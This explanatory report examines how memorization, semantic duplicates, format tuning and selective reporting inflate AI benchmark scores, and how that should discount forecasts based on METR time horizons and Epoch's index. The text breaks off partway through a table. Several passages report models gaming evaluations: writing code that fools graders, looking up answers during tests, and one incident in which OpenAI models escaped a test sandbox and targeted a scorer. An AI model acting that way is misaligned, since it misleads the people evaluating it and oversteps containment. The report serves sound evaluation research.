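# How Memorization and Shortcuts Should Discount AI Forecasts Based on Benchmarks

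## How does a benchmark score become a forecast of transformative AI?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a scoring rule, that researchers use to compare AI models. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of real issues from large open-source software projects, and a model solves an issue when its fix passes automatic tests. Developers and outside testers publish scores for most major models, so benchmarks supply much of the evidence on how fast AI is improving. Many forecasters extend the trend in those scores to estimate when AI will reach some milestone. Critics reply that part of the trend doesn't reflect improvement, because a model may have seen the test questions in training or found a loophole in the grading. If so, the forecast date may be too early. Forecasters and their critics disagree about whether the date should be later, and by how much.

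The milestone being forecast is usually transformative AI, meaning AI with economic or scientific effects on the scale of the industrial revolution. No test measures that, so forecasters substitute a narrower milestone. A common one is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) defines as systems able to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Others are the automation of AI research, or the ability to finish a software project that would take a person a month. The choice of milestone can move the forecast by decades. In a large survey of AI researchers that the paper discusses, the median year for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for full automation of labour, which also requires employers to deploy the machines, was 2116. Benchmark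 trends are evidence only about capability, so forecasting the pace of adoption requires other evidence.

### From score to date

To turn benchmark scores into a date, a forecaster chooses a measure, plots the scores of frontier models (the most capable at the time of their release) against time, and fits a curve. The forecaster then chooses a threshold on that measure to represent transformative AI and extends the curve to find the date when it reaches the threshold. The forecast also assumes, without support from the calculation, that a model that crosses the threshold can do the work the threshold represents.

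Percentage scores are an awkward measure for forecasting because they cannot rise above 100. According to Sarma and colleagues, leading benchmarks often saturate (models come so close to the ceiling that the test no longer separates them) within two years of release. Researchers then write a harder test, whose scores are not comparable with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that this makes it impossible to draw a long trend line.

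Lewis (2026) raises a more basic worry about the vertical axis in *General capability*. He argues that any claim about the speed of progress needs a scale on which each unit always means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius always means the same amount of warming, and that no measure of AI capability has this property. If he is right, a straight line on a chart of AI progress may be straight because of the choice of axis. Forecasters have mostly proceeded anyway, using two measures designed to outlast any single test.

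### METR's time horizon

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. That length is the time a skilled person needs, not the time the model runs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest take seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. One of the eight-hour tasks is to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies by rewriting parts of it for a graphics processor.

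METR first paid professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt most of the tasks, and used the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. For 21 tasks, the researchers used their own estimates. The professionals had no prior knowledge of the project, so a "two-hour task" is one that takes a capable newcomer two hours. On a small set of issues from METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it.

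Next, each model attempts every task about eight times, with software that lets it run commands and use tools. The researchers convert each result to success or failure, using a human-level score as the pass mark where the task has a continuous score. They then fit a logistic curve for each model:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the probability of success, t is the human time for the task, and σ is the function 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. The fit yields two numbers per model: h, the 50% time horizon, and β, which determines how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A ratio of five implies a β of about 0.86 with natural logarithms, which gives a success rate of roughly 36% on tasks twice as long as the 50%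 horizon and 12% on tasks ten times as long.

The smooth curve hides uneven performance across tasks of similar length. METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Yet on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The last step is to regress log h on the model's release date. A straight line on this scale means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time, the calendar time in which the frontier horizon doubles. Kwa and colleagues estimated that the horizon doubled every 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240) between GPT-2 in 2019, with a horizon of 2 seconds, and o3 in 2025, with a horizon of about 110 minutes.

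The paper sets the threshold at one month of work, or 167 hours. It argues that new employees begin to be useful at about that point, so a model with a time horizon that long might pick up the context of a job as a new employee does. It could not rule out that such a system would be transformative even at 50% reliability. When o3 was released in April 2025, its horizon was 110 minutes. Going from there to 167 hours takes about six and a half doublings, or 3.7 years at 207 days each, which gives a date at the end of 2028. The paper's central estimate is later, mid-2029, because it extrapolated from a fitted line and o3 lay above that line.

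It is much less certain that a month on this scale would amount to a month of ordinary work. METR's tasks are scored automatically, involve no other people or agents, and seldom penalize mistakes. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are so contrived that the results provide almost no evidence about the automation of real jobs. That claim is stronger than the original paper's evidence supports, since models did worse on "messier" tasks but improved on them at a similar rate. But the messier tasks came from the same automatically scored suite, so this result is only partial evidence about how models would do in a real workplace.

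### Epoch's Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI progress, gets its long trend line by pooling many benchmarks. Its Capabilities Index uses the method of Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who fitted one equation, score = σ(α(C − D)), to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability; a model whose C equals a benchmark's D should score 50%. Two models that took different tests can still be compared if other models took both sets. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so the researchers fixed it using one benchmark, and Epoch rescales the result for publication. A single number for capability is a simplification, and Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models scored higher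 than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and lower than predicted on a test involving images. Even so, C predicts the logarithm of METR's time horizons well (R² = 0.85), though a flaw common to both sets of tests would not disturb that agreement. Because the index pools many benchmarks, a leak of one test's questions moves C only a little, but training aimed at public benchmarks in general could raise many of the scores together.

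### Where the two trends stand

Both trends have steepened since those papers, though it is hard to say by how much. Time Horizon 1.1 (METR, January 2026), which has 228 tasks, puts the doubling time at 196.5 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Some of the apparent speed-up came from the change of tasks. On the new suite, the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes while the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell, which makes the trend steeper even though the models did not change. The longest tasks were also the least well measured, because only five of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more had ratings based on human completion times.

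By spring the best models were failing few of the tasks. A logistic fit needs failures as well as successes to locate the 50% point, and *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) noted that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval of 5 to 66 hours. Choices in the analysis also began to matter more. In March METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and older models' by less. Since May METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the Time Horizon 1.1 suite.

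In November 2026, METR published new evaluations of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about one human work week and the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months. Both figures are third-hand and deserve some caution.

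Ho and colleagues found that the frontier on the index rose by 0.55 units a year up to late 2025, about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Their naive extrapolation to October 2028, converted into METR's measure, gave a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. Progress may have sped up since. METR found that Anthropic's models have climbed the company's own version of the index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR's researchers had unusual access for that study, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. They also cautioned, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*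 (2026), that the index covers tasks whose results are easy to verify and may overstate the real improvement.

### The argument for a discount

Benchmark inflation is the amount by which a measured score exceeds what the model would score on fresh tasks of the same kind and difficulty. The argument that forecasters should discount for it has four premises:

1. Part of the measured gain is benchmark inflation.
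2. The inflation affects the fitted trend or the remaining distance to the threshold.
3. The forecast does not already allow for the inflation.
4. The inflated part of the gain does not help toward the target.

Therefore the forecast date should be later.

Each premise can fail while the others hold. There is good reason to suspect some inflation in benchmark scores. Sarma and colleagues report documented contamination (test items in the training data) across widely used benchmarks, and the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that models now more often exploit loopholes in evaluations. But finding a test item in the training data does not show that it raised the model's score, and a benchmark with private or newly written items may have little inflation to remove.

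Inflated scores do not always change the forecast date. Suppose a forecaster sets the threshold by observing which score corresponds to useful work in practice, and every score, past and future, is ten points too high. The threshold is then also ten points too high, so the errors cancel. They do not cancel if the threshold comes from outside the test, such as a month of human work. A uniform overstatement then makes models look closer to the threshold than they are, and one that grows with each model generation also makes the fitted line too steep.

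Subtracting a standard allowance for loopholes from METR's published trend may count the same error twice. Before publishing a horizon, METR searches the runs for cases in which the agent exploited a flaw in the scoring, and human reviewers decide whether to re-score them. The January revision also changed or dropped some tasks that were easy to exploit this way. Anyone who subtracts the allowance has to show that the reviewers missed enough cases to justify it.

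Memorized material is sometimes useful in practice. A model that has memorized the fixes for thousands of common software bugs will get an inflated score on a test of those bugs, but it can still fix them for a paying customer. It is much more doubtful that the same knowledge would help it do original AI research, so this premise may hold for one stand-in for transformative AI and fail for another.

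The discount for inflation is also separate from the doubt about whether test tasks resemble real work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google that models handle far shorter tasks there than the benchmark trends imply. Even if he is right, the cause need not be memorization or loopholes. A model might do just as well on a fresh set of tidy, automatically scored tasks and still struggle with messier tasks at work. Its benchmark score would then not be inflated, and the forecast would be too early because the test tasks don't resemble real work.

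## How can a score rise without the ability it is meant to measure?

The argument for a discount starts from the premise that part of the measured gain is inflation. Scores can be inflated in at least seven ways, and a precaution against one often does nothing about the others. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) argues that keeping test items private stops only the leak of the items themselves. A model can still train on very similar problems or find the answers during the test.

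Memorization means the model has learned an answer or a worked solution from its training data. A shortcut is a cue or loophole that yields the right answer or a passing grade without the ability being measured. Some gains partly reflect real skill, and one source of score inflation doesn't involve the model.

### Memorized answers

The simplest case is a test item that appears word for word in the training data. ZebraLogic is a benchmark of 1,000 logic puzzles, each solved by filling in a grid from a list of clues. The Allen Institute for AI reports ZebraLogic scores for its language model Olmo 3 and publishes the model's training data. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched that data and found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the puzzles, with their solutions, in the set for the final training stage. Olmo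 3's score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during that stage, and they think the copies are the likely reason. The copies probably added no more than those 4.5 points, and some of the rise may be ordinary improvement, since the previous stage raised the score from 18% to 28.4% without any copies.

Leaked test items can also mislead researchers about which training methods work. Some studies had reported that Qwen2.5, a family of open models, improved on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 even when training rewarded random or incorrect answers. The same training seldom helped Llama, another open family. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the difference to test problems in Qwen2.5's training data, and introduces a program that generates new arithmetic problems to check such results on problems that haven't leaked.

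A semantic duplicate is a training item that is worded differently from a test item but is so similar in content that a model that learns to solve it can also solve the test item. One exercise in MBPP, a set of beginners' Python exercises, is to write a function that computes the volume of a sphere. Olmo 3's training data contains the same function in another programming language. Another MBPP exercise is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any stretch of a binary string. The matching training item is to find the largest sum of any stretch of a list of numbers, which takes the same algorithm.

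The sphere example is a clear case of memorization. The binary string example is less clear, because a programmer who learned the algorithm from one problem and recognized its use in the other would get credit for skill. Semantic duplicates therefore range from memorization to ordinary learning, and separating the two takes judgment.

### Practice on the format

Some tests require answers in a strict format. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 21.1% required structured output such as JSON, a data format that programs can read. A model that gets the answer right but misplaces a bracket may score zero. Training it on the format would then raise its score without making it better at the subject being tested.

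*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) treats tuning to a test's format as equivalent to a leak, because both make the items predictable. This equivalence is too coarse for forecasting. If a test requires valid JSON, for example, learning to produce it is useful at work, so the gain is partly real skill. The later score may also be accurate if formatting errors had hidden some of what the model knew and made the earlier score too low. The rise in scores would then still overstate the growth in the model's knowledge.

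### Shortcuts

A test can contain cues that give away the answer. Bean and colleagues cite AIME, an American mathematics contest that bans calculators and so uses numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model could learn to treat a tidy intermediate result as a sign that it is on the right track. Problems outside contests don't offer this hint, and Bean and colleagues warn that AIME scores would not predict performance on larger numbers, where language models struggle. Similarly, a model can sometimes rule out the wrong options on a multiple-choice test without being able to work out the right one.

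A model with web access can look up the solution during the test. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a search agent, Tongyi Deep Research, that abandoned its own reasoning on a medical question once it found the question and its answer on a homework-help site. On MedMCQA, an older medical benchmark, the agent could retrieve the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. Finding answers this way affected overall scores by at most 4% on the benchmarks tested. Web search as a whole raised the agent's MedMCQA score from 72.5% to 87.3%. Much of that gain may be legitimate, since a test could reasonably reward finding relevant medical information, though not finding the test question with its answer attached.

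A model without web access can sometimes still find the answer in the files it is given. Angulo and colleagues note that coding tasks based on real bugs sometimes come with the project's version history, which contains the later fix.

Another shortcut is to satisfy the grader without solving the task. Suppose a coding test checks a sorting function on three lists. A model could write a program that recognizes those lists and returns the expected outputs. The program would pass but couldn't sort any other list. Angulo and colleagues distinguish this from looking up the solution by asking whether the model gained information about the answer or changed what the scorer does with an answer.

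A single run can involve both. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their isolated test environment and broke into another company's systems. OpenAI's first disclosure said the models had reached an answer key, while an independent investigation concluded that they were targeting the scorer. Angulo and colleagues caution that OpenAI had deliberately relaxed its safety settings for the test, so the incident can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

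### The best of many attempts

A developer can also inflate a score by testing many versions of a model and reporting only the best. The leaderboard Chatbot Arena ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Chatbot Arena let a few large developers, including Meta, Google and Amazon, test several versions privately and publish a score for only one. In the paper's simulation, testing ten versions raised the highest score by about 100 points.

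If ten versions of a model have the same true score and their measured scores vary randomly around it, following a normal distribution, the highest will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the true score. If the versions differ in quality, choosing the highest score also tends to select a better model, so part of the gain is real. The part due to luck comes from reporting only the best score, rather than from memorization or a shortcut.

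A milder form of selection occurs across the whole field, even when no developer cheats. Bean and colleagues point out that when researchers work for years to improve scores on a popular benchmark, the methods that survive are the ones that suit that benchmark.

### Duplicates in Olmo 3's training data

Semantic duplicates are the hardest of these routes to rule out, because a developer can remove every copy of a test and still leave them in the training data. Spiesberger and colleagues studied how common these duplicates are and how they affect scores. They chose Olmo 3 because they could inspect its training data, and used the version with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

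They searched the data with an embedding model, which converts each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists. They applied it to 1% of the general text from the first phase of training and all of the later fine-tuning data. For each test item, they took the 100 closest training texts and had a language model judge which were duplicates.

Every MBPP exercise had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 77.5% of the problems in CodeForces, a benchmark of competitive-programming problems. Harder CodeForces problems were about as likely to have one as easier problems. The share depends heavily on how many of the closest texts one checks for each problem, and it was 28.4% when only the single closest text was counted. The true share could therefore be higher than 77.5%, particularly as the search covered so little of the general text. MuSR, a benchmark that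 includes long murder mysteries with a logical solution, had no duplicates.

These figures use a broad definition of a duplicate. In the revised version of the paper, Spiesberger and colleagues sorted the confirmed pairs by type. Among the CodeForces pairs, 63.2% had different problem statements that called for the same algorithm, and only about a quarter were restatements or paraphrases in the same language. For MBPP, the shares were 42.9% and about a fifth. One prompt for the judging model also allowed a match when the training problem supplied an important insight for a major part of the test problem, even if it didn't supply a full solution. Someone who regards reusing an algorithm as skill would put the contamination rate well below the headline figures, but the breakdown can't provide a corrected rate because it counts pairs rather than problems.

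Standard filters miss most of this material because they compare wording. The usual method is n-gram matching, which flags a training text if it shares a run of n consecutive words with a test item. Spiesberger and colleagues checked the published descriptions of nine model releases, including GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Where they gave a run length, it was between 10 and 20 words. Only the Gemini 2.5 report mentioned a filter based on meaning, and it gave no details. A search for 13 matching words will not connect a Python exercise about a sphere with a function in another language. But it should catch a verbatim copy of a logic puzzle, so the ZebraLogic copies must have survived for some other reason.

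### Training on half of a benchmark

To test whether duplicates raise scores, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 (trained it further on a small dataset) using duplicates of half the items in a benchmark. They then measured its score on the "seen" half, the "unseen" half, and a control benchmark meant to test the same ability. Memorization should raise only the score on the seen half, while a broad improvement should raise all three. If scores rise on both halves but not on the control, they call it shallow generalization, meaning that the model has improved at this benchmark but not at related ones.

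They ran the experiment with exact copies and with semantic duplicates. For MuSR, they generated new stories from the logical structure of the original mysteries, and in some versions changed details that did not affect the solution. For ZebraLogic, they reworded the clues, reordered them or replaced categories such as colours with shapes. For MBPP, they paraphrased the questions and wrote alternative solutions. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, supplied worked reasoning for the training examples. The scores below are percentages, and ranges cover the different versions of the semantic duplicates.

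| Benchmark | Duplicates | Before training | Seen half | Unseen half | Control benchmark, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | Exact | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | TrueDetective: 28.3, 27.7 |
| MuSR | Semantic | 66.0 | 85.7–87.5 | 86.0–87.9 | TrueDetective: 28.3, 28.3–29.8 |
| ZebraLogic | Exact | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | ARC Challenge: 50.1, 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic | Semantic | 36.9 | 28.0–39.2 | 28.4–36.8 | ARC Challenge: 50.1, 49.3–50.7 |
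| MBPP | Exact | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | HumanEval: 55.3, 49.2 |
| MBPP | Semantic | 46.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 | HumanEval: 55.3, 67.0 |

The MuSR results closely fit the idea of shallow generalization. The score rose by about 20 points on both halves, whether the training used exact copies or new stories, and barely changed on the control. Olmo 3 reached about 82% when trained on reasoning from GPT-4.1 mini, which scores 84.0% on MuSR, and about 87% when trained on reasoning from Opus 4.5, which scores 91.6%. This suggests that Olmo 3 was learning its teacher's way of solving this sort of mystery, and not only the answers to particular ones.

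The other two benchmarks fit the pattern less well. On ZebraLogic, exact copies helped on both halves, but semantic duplicates barely helped even on the seen half, and one version lowered the score by almost nine points. On MBPP, exact copies produced mostly memorization, raising the score by nearly 17 points on the seen half and about 2 on the unseen half.

Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP problems raised scores on the unseen half by about 7 points and on HumanEval, a different coding benchmark, by almost 12, which is a broader improvement in coding by the study's own test. Spiesberger and colleagues suggest that the duplicates' varied, carefully written solutions required some real generalization. They also warn that the MBPP results are noisy, with unexplained differences of about 6 points between the two halves. So the clearest support for the paper's title comes from one of the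 three benchmarks.

They also trained Olmo 3 on the texts closest to each benchmark, excluding those chosen as duplicates, and scores hardly rose. This suggests that duplicates raise scores more than merely similar texts do. The comparison is weak for MuSR, though, because even the closest texts in Olmo 3's data did not resemble a MuSR mystery.

### A realistic amount of contamination

Training a model only on duplicates is an extreme case, so Spiesberger and colleagues also ran a more realistic test. From their MBPP search, they estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 training items duplicated a given test item. They applied that rate to half of the MuSR mysteries by creating four duplicates of each of 125 items, which made up 500 of the 10,000 items in a fine-tuning set, or 5%. For comparison, they trained a second model on a clean set.

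The first version of the paper reported a clear gain on seen items but described the evidence on unseen items as mixed. The revised version gives results for three small open models. After ten passes through the data, the contaminated models beat the clean ones on unseen items by 11.4 points for Olmo 3, 9.9 for Qwen3-8B and 11.4 for Qwen3.5-9B, all statistically significant at the 5% level. The gains on seen items were larger, at 13 to 17 points. But after five passes, the gains on unseen items were about −1, 5 and 13 points, so the effect depends considerably on the model and the length of training.

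The rate is also probably unrealistic for MuSR. It was estimated from beginners' programming exercises, which are common online, while the search found no naturally occurring duplicates of MuSR. An appendix to the revised paper reports far fewer duplicates, with tens to a hundred per MBPP exercise and a few per CodeForces problem among roughly 350 million texts. A rate of 4 in 10,000 would mean about 140,000 per item. The lower counts may partly reflect how few texts the judging model checked, but the gap is large enough that the 10-point result is better read as a possible effect of contamination than as an estimate of its usual effect.

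Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge that small models with public training data may not represent the leading ones. They expect their results to understate contamination in leading models. Leading developers train on far more text, and many now generate rephrased versions of existing material, so their data may contain more duplicates than Olmo 3's. This is plausible, but nobody outside those companies can check it. The researchers also warn against treating the results as a debunking of language models, because the results suggest only that recent gains are partly real and partly shallow.

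### Why a held-out half is not enough

A common check for memorization is to hold back part of a benchmark and see whether the model does worse on it. That check would have found almost nothing on MuSR. After training on exact copies of half the benchmark, Olmo 3 scored 87.9% on that half and 87.3% on the unseen half, a gap of 0.6 points. Both scores were more than 21 points higher than before the training.

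The check fails because the same procedure generated all the MuSR mysteries. They share a structure, so a model that learns it from one half can use it on the other. Angulo and colleagues recommend generating fresh test items from a published program as one defence against this problem, but the MuSR result suggests that the new items would need to differ in structure too. Similarly, researchers who measure score inflation by comparing an old test with a fresh one will miss more of the shallow generalization the more closely the new test resembles the old.

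Whether this is inflation depends on what counts as a fresh task of the same kind. Olmo 3's score after training was accurate for murder mysteries from the MuSR generator, but too high for multi-step reasoning about a long text, which MuSR was meant to measure. A forecaster extrapolating to the automation of research needs the broader definition, since nobody expects that work to follow a benchmark's template.

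Detecting shallow generalization therefore requires a second benchmark that tests the same ability in a different way. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) draws this principle from the social sciences. If several tests measure mathematical reasoning, their scores should converge to some degree. A jump on only one test suggests that the model has learned something about that test.

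The second benchmark must also be able to register an improvement, and the controls in the Soft Contamination study may not have been able to. The TrueDetective paper describes its benchmark as undoable for GPT-3, so Olmo 3's score of 28% may come mostly from guessing, and a modest gain in reasoning might not show. ARC Challenge consists of school science questions, which have little in common with logic grids. HumanEval, the only control on which scores rose, is also the closest match, since it and MBPP both ask for short Python functions.

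## How large is the inflation when researchers measure it?

The most direct way to measure inflation is to write a fresh test that matches a public one and give both to the same models. If a model scores 80% on the public test and 74% on the fresh one, the estimated inflation is 6 points. The fresh questions must be new to the models, and they must be as hard as the public ones so that the gap doesn't include a difference in difficulty. A closely matched test, like a held-out half of a benchmark, does not detect shallow generalization.

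### Fresh problems in school arithmetic

GSM8k is a set of about 8,500 grade-school arithmetic word problems that OpenAI released in 2021. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) measures inflation on it using GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems that the data company Scale AI paid people to write. Each writer saw three GSM8k problems and wrote a new one that took a set number of steps to solve, without help from a language model. Other people then solved the new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded it if their answer differed from the intended one.

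The two sets seem closely matched. People who tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem among five succeeded 21.8% of the time, against 20% by chance. In 15 minutes, annotators solved an average of 4.4 problems from GSM1k and 4.1 from GSM8k, so GSM1k may be slightly easier. Two older models that had not trained on GSM8k did about equally well on both sets. However, one, GPT-2, solved under 1% of either set, so its result provides little evidence.

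The largest drop was 8.0 points, for Yi-6B-Chat, a small open model that scored 43.7% on GSM8k and 35.7% on GSM1k. Microsoft's Phi-2 lost 6.3 points and Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct lost 6.2. Among the leading models of the time, GPT-4o lost 0.2 points, while Claude 3 Opus scored 2.2 points higher on GSM1k. An online summary by Zhang and colleagues still gives a maximum drop of 13 points, but the latest version of the paper reports 8.

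The gaps for leading models are small but not zero. The published z-scores imply a standard error of about one point for models that score around 90%, so the test could easily miss inflation of one or two points.

Zhang and colleagues suggest two reasons why the leading models did so well. Their developers may have filtered the training data more carefully, or the models may have been good enough at arithmetic that they didn't need to remember the answers. The researchers lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only one of Mistral's models without a gap, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

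Zhang and colleagues also found that models more likely to generate the GSM8k problems tended to have larger gaps, though the relationship was loose. The Llemma models had seen a few GSM8k problems in training but showed almost no inflation. The Math-Shepherd model lost 7.2 points although it showed little sign of having memorized the text. They suspect that its training leaked information about the correct reasoning steps.

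### A retrospective holdout for TruthfulQA

Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Inflation*, set a stricter standard for matching. They call a fresh test a retro-holdout if it could pass for a part of the original benchmark that its creators had kept back. To qualify, it must pass four statistical tests:

- Models that predate the benchmark score about the same on both sets.
- The questions in the two sets are about equally similar in meaning, as measured by an embedding model.
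- A language model trained to tell the sets apart does no better than chance.
- People can't tell the sets apart either.

"Benchmark Inflation: Revealing LLM Performance Gaps Using Retro-Holdouts" built a retro-holdout, a set of new questions designed to match the originals, for part of TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions. Across 20 models, scores were up to 16 points lower on the new questions. The gap was 13.1 points for GPT-3.5, 11.1 for GPT-4 and 8.5 for Mistral 7B.

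These gaps are less certain than the four tests suggest, because the tests could have missed a difference in difficulty. For two of the three older models, the margin of error on the difficulty comparison was 7 to 8 points, so a moderate difference could account for part of the gap. Haimes and colleagues also ran their tests on GSM1k and found it distinguishable from GSM8k, so the arithmetic gaps may have a similar problem.

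GPT-4 lost 11 points on TruthfulQA and gained about one on GSM1k, so a model's inflation on one benchmark is a poor guide to its inflation on another. This is possibly because a model can answer a question about a misconception largely by remembering the accepted answer, while a model that can do arithmetic gains little from having seen the problem before.

Some studies report much larger drops because they use a different kind of test. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) reports performance losses of more than 50% when researchers subtly changed the conditions of familiar school problems. A changed problem can mislead anyone who knows the original, so it is harder than a new problem of the same kind. The loss shows that models rely on recall, but it isn't an estimate of how inflated benchmark scores are.

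### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

Coding benchmarks matter more to current forecasts than arithmetic or trivia benchmarks do. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues it helped curate in 2024. It explained in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that models had seen some of the answers, which raises scores, and that some tests reject correct fixes, which lowers them.

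OpenAI looked for memorized answers by having GPT-5 question three other models about every task for up to 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. All three could reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions. Given a short hint, GPT-5.2 produced the exact condition that developers had added to Django, a web framework. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the changed code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash recited details of both the problem and the fix from only the task's ID number. OpenAI published examples but no count, so the audit doesn't show how common such recall was.

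The other part of the audit covered 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. For example, one test required a function name that the task description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out, and another 5.1% had other problems.

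These percentages apply only to a sample of tasks chosen because models struggled with them. The 82 flawed tasks are about 16% of the whole benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* gave 59.4% as the share of all tasks. If that were right, a model without inside knowledge could hardly score above 41%, but the best score at the time was 80.9%.

The audit doesn't measure either effect in points, so the score could be too high or too low overall. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its written reasoning on one of them drew on knowledge of a later Django release. If it solved all 31 because of memory, memory raised its score by 6.2 points. But if GPT-5.2 also wrote correct fixes for the other 51 or so flawed tasks and the tests rejected them, the flaws lowered its score by about 10 points. Both figures are guesses based on extreme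 assumptions, and memory may also have helped on tasks with sound tests.

Lenient tests also inflate scores. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three coding systems in which 7.8% of the patches that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests were wrong. OpenAI's conclusion that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect models' exposure to it during training may be true, but it goes beyond what the audit measured.

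### How much do models rely on familiar code?

*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) had earlier tested for memorization by giving models a description of a bug and asking which file contained it, without showing them the code. The best models were right up to 76% of the time, according to the abstract. The models may have remembered the particular bug, but a programmer who knows Django well could also often guess the file. Naming the file is only one step towards a fix, so the 76% can't be converted into points of inflation.

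Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, came closer to measuring the size of the inflation by disguising the code. They reworded each issue, renamed files and functions, changed the order of definitions and rewrote the code near the bug without changing what it did. A class called QuerySet, for example, might become LedgerSuite. The bug stayed the same, and software translated the model's work back so that the researchers could grade it with the original tests.

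On SWE-bench Verified, the disguise lowered scores by 6.0 to 14.4 points across four models: GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-v4-Flash and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. To check whether the disguise had just made the code harder to read, Chen and colleagues also applied it to tasks written after the models' release. On those tasks, the models took more steps but solved about as many as they did without the disguise. This suggests that most of the loss on SWE-bench Verified came from removing something the models recognized.

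Some of that loss isn't inflation as a forecaster would define it. Renaming had the largest effect of any single change, and knowing the names in a popular project is useful to someone who works on it. The comparison also depends on where the newer tasks came from, because the models would have less familiarity to lose on tasks from less famous projects. But general familiarity isn't the whole explanation. In a separate test, human experts judged that each model could recall parts of the actual patch or its tests for more than 18% of the tasks.

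### Coding scores without internet access

A model that hasn't memorized a fix may still be able to look it up. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* measured how much this helps. Its author, Jain, works at Cursor, which sells a coding tool and makes its own model, Composer. The results were public by July 2026, when Hyrax's *63% of Top SWE-Bench Wins Were Lookups, Not Solves* reported on them.

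Jain ran models on two sets of already fixed bugs, SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual. In the standard setup, models could use the web and read the project's version history. In the strict setup, he deleted the history and blocked internet access except to a list of sites that supply software packages. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved at its highest effort setting, if it has one.

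| Model | Multilingual, standard | Multilingual, strict | Gap in points | Gap on SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.16 | 82.03 | 9.1 | 14.1 (87.1 to 73.0) |
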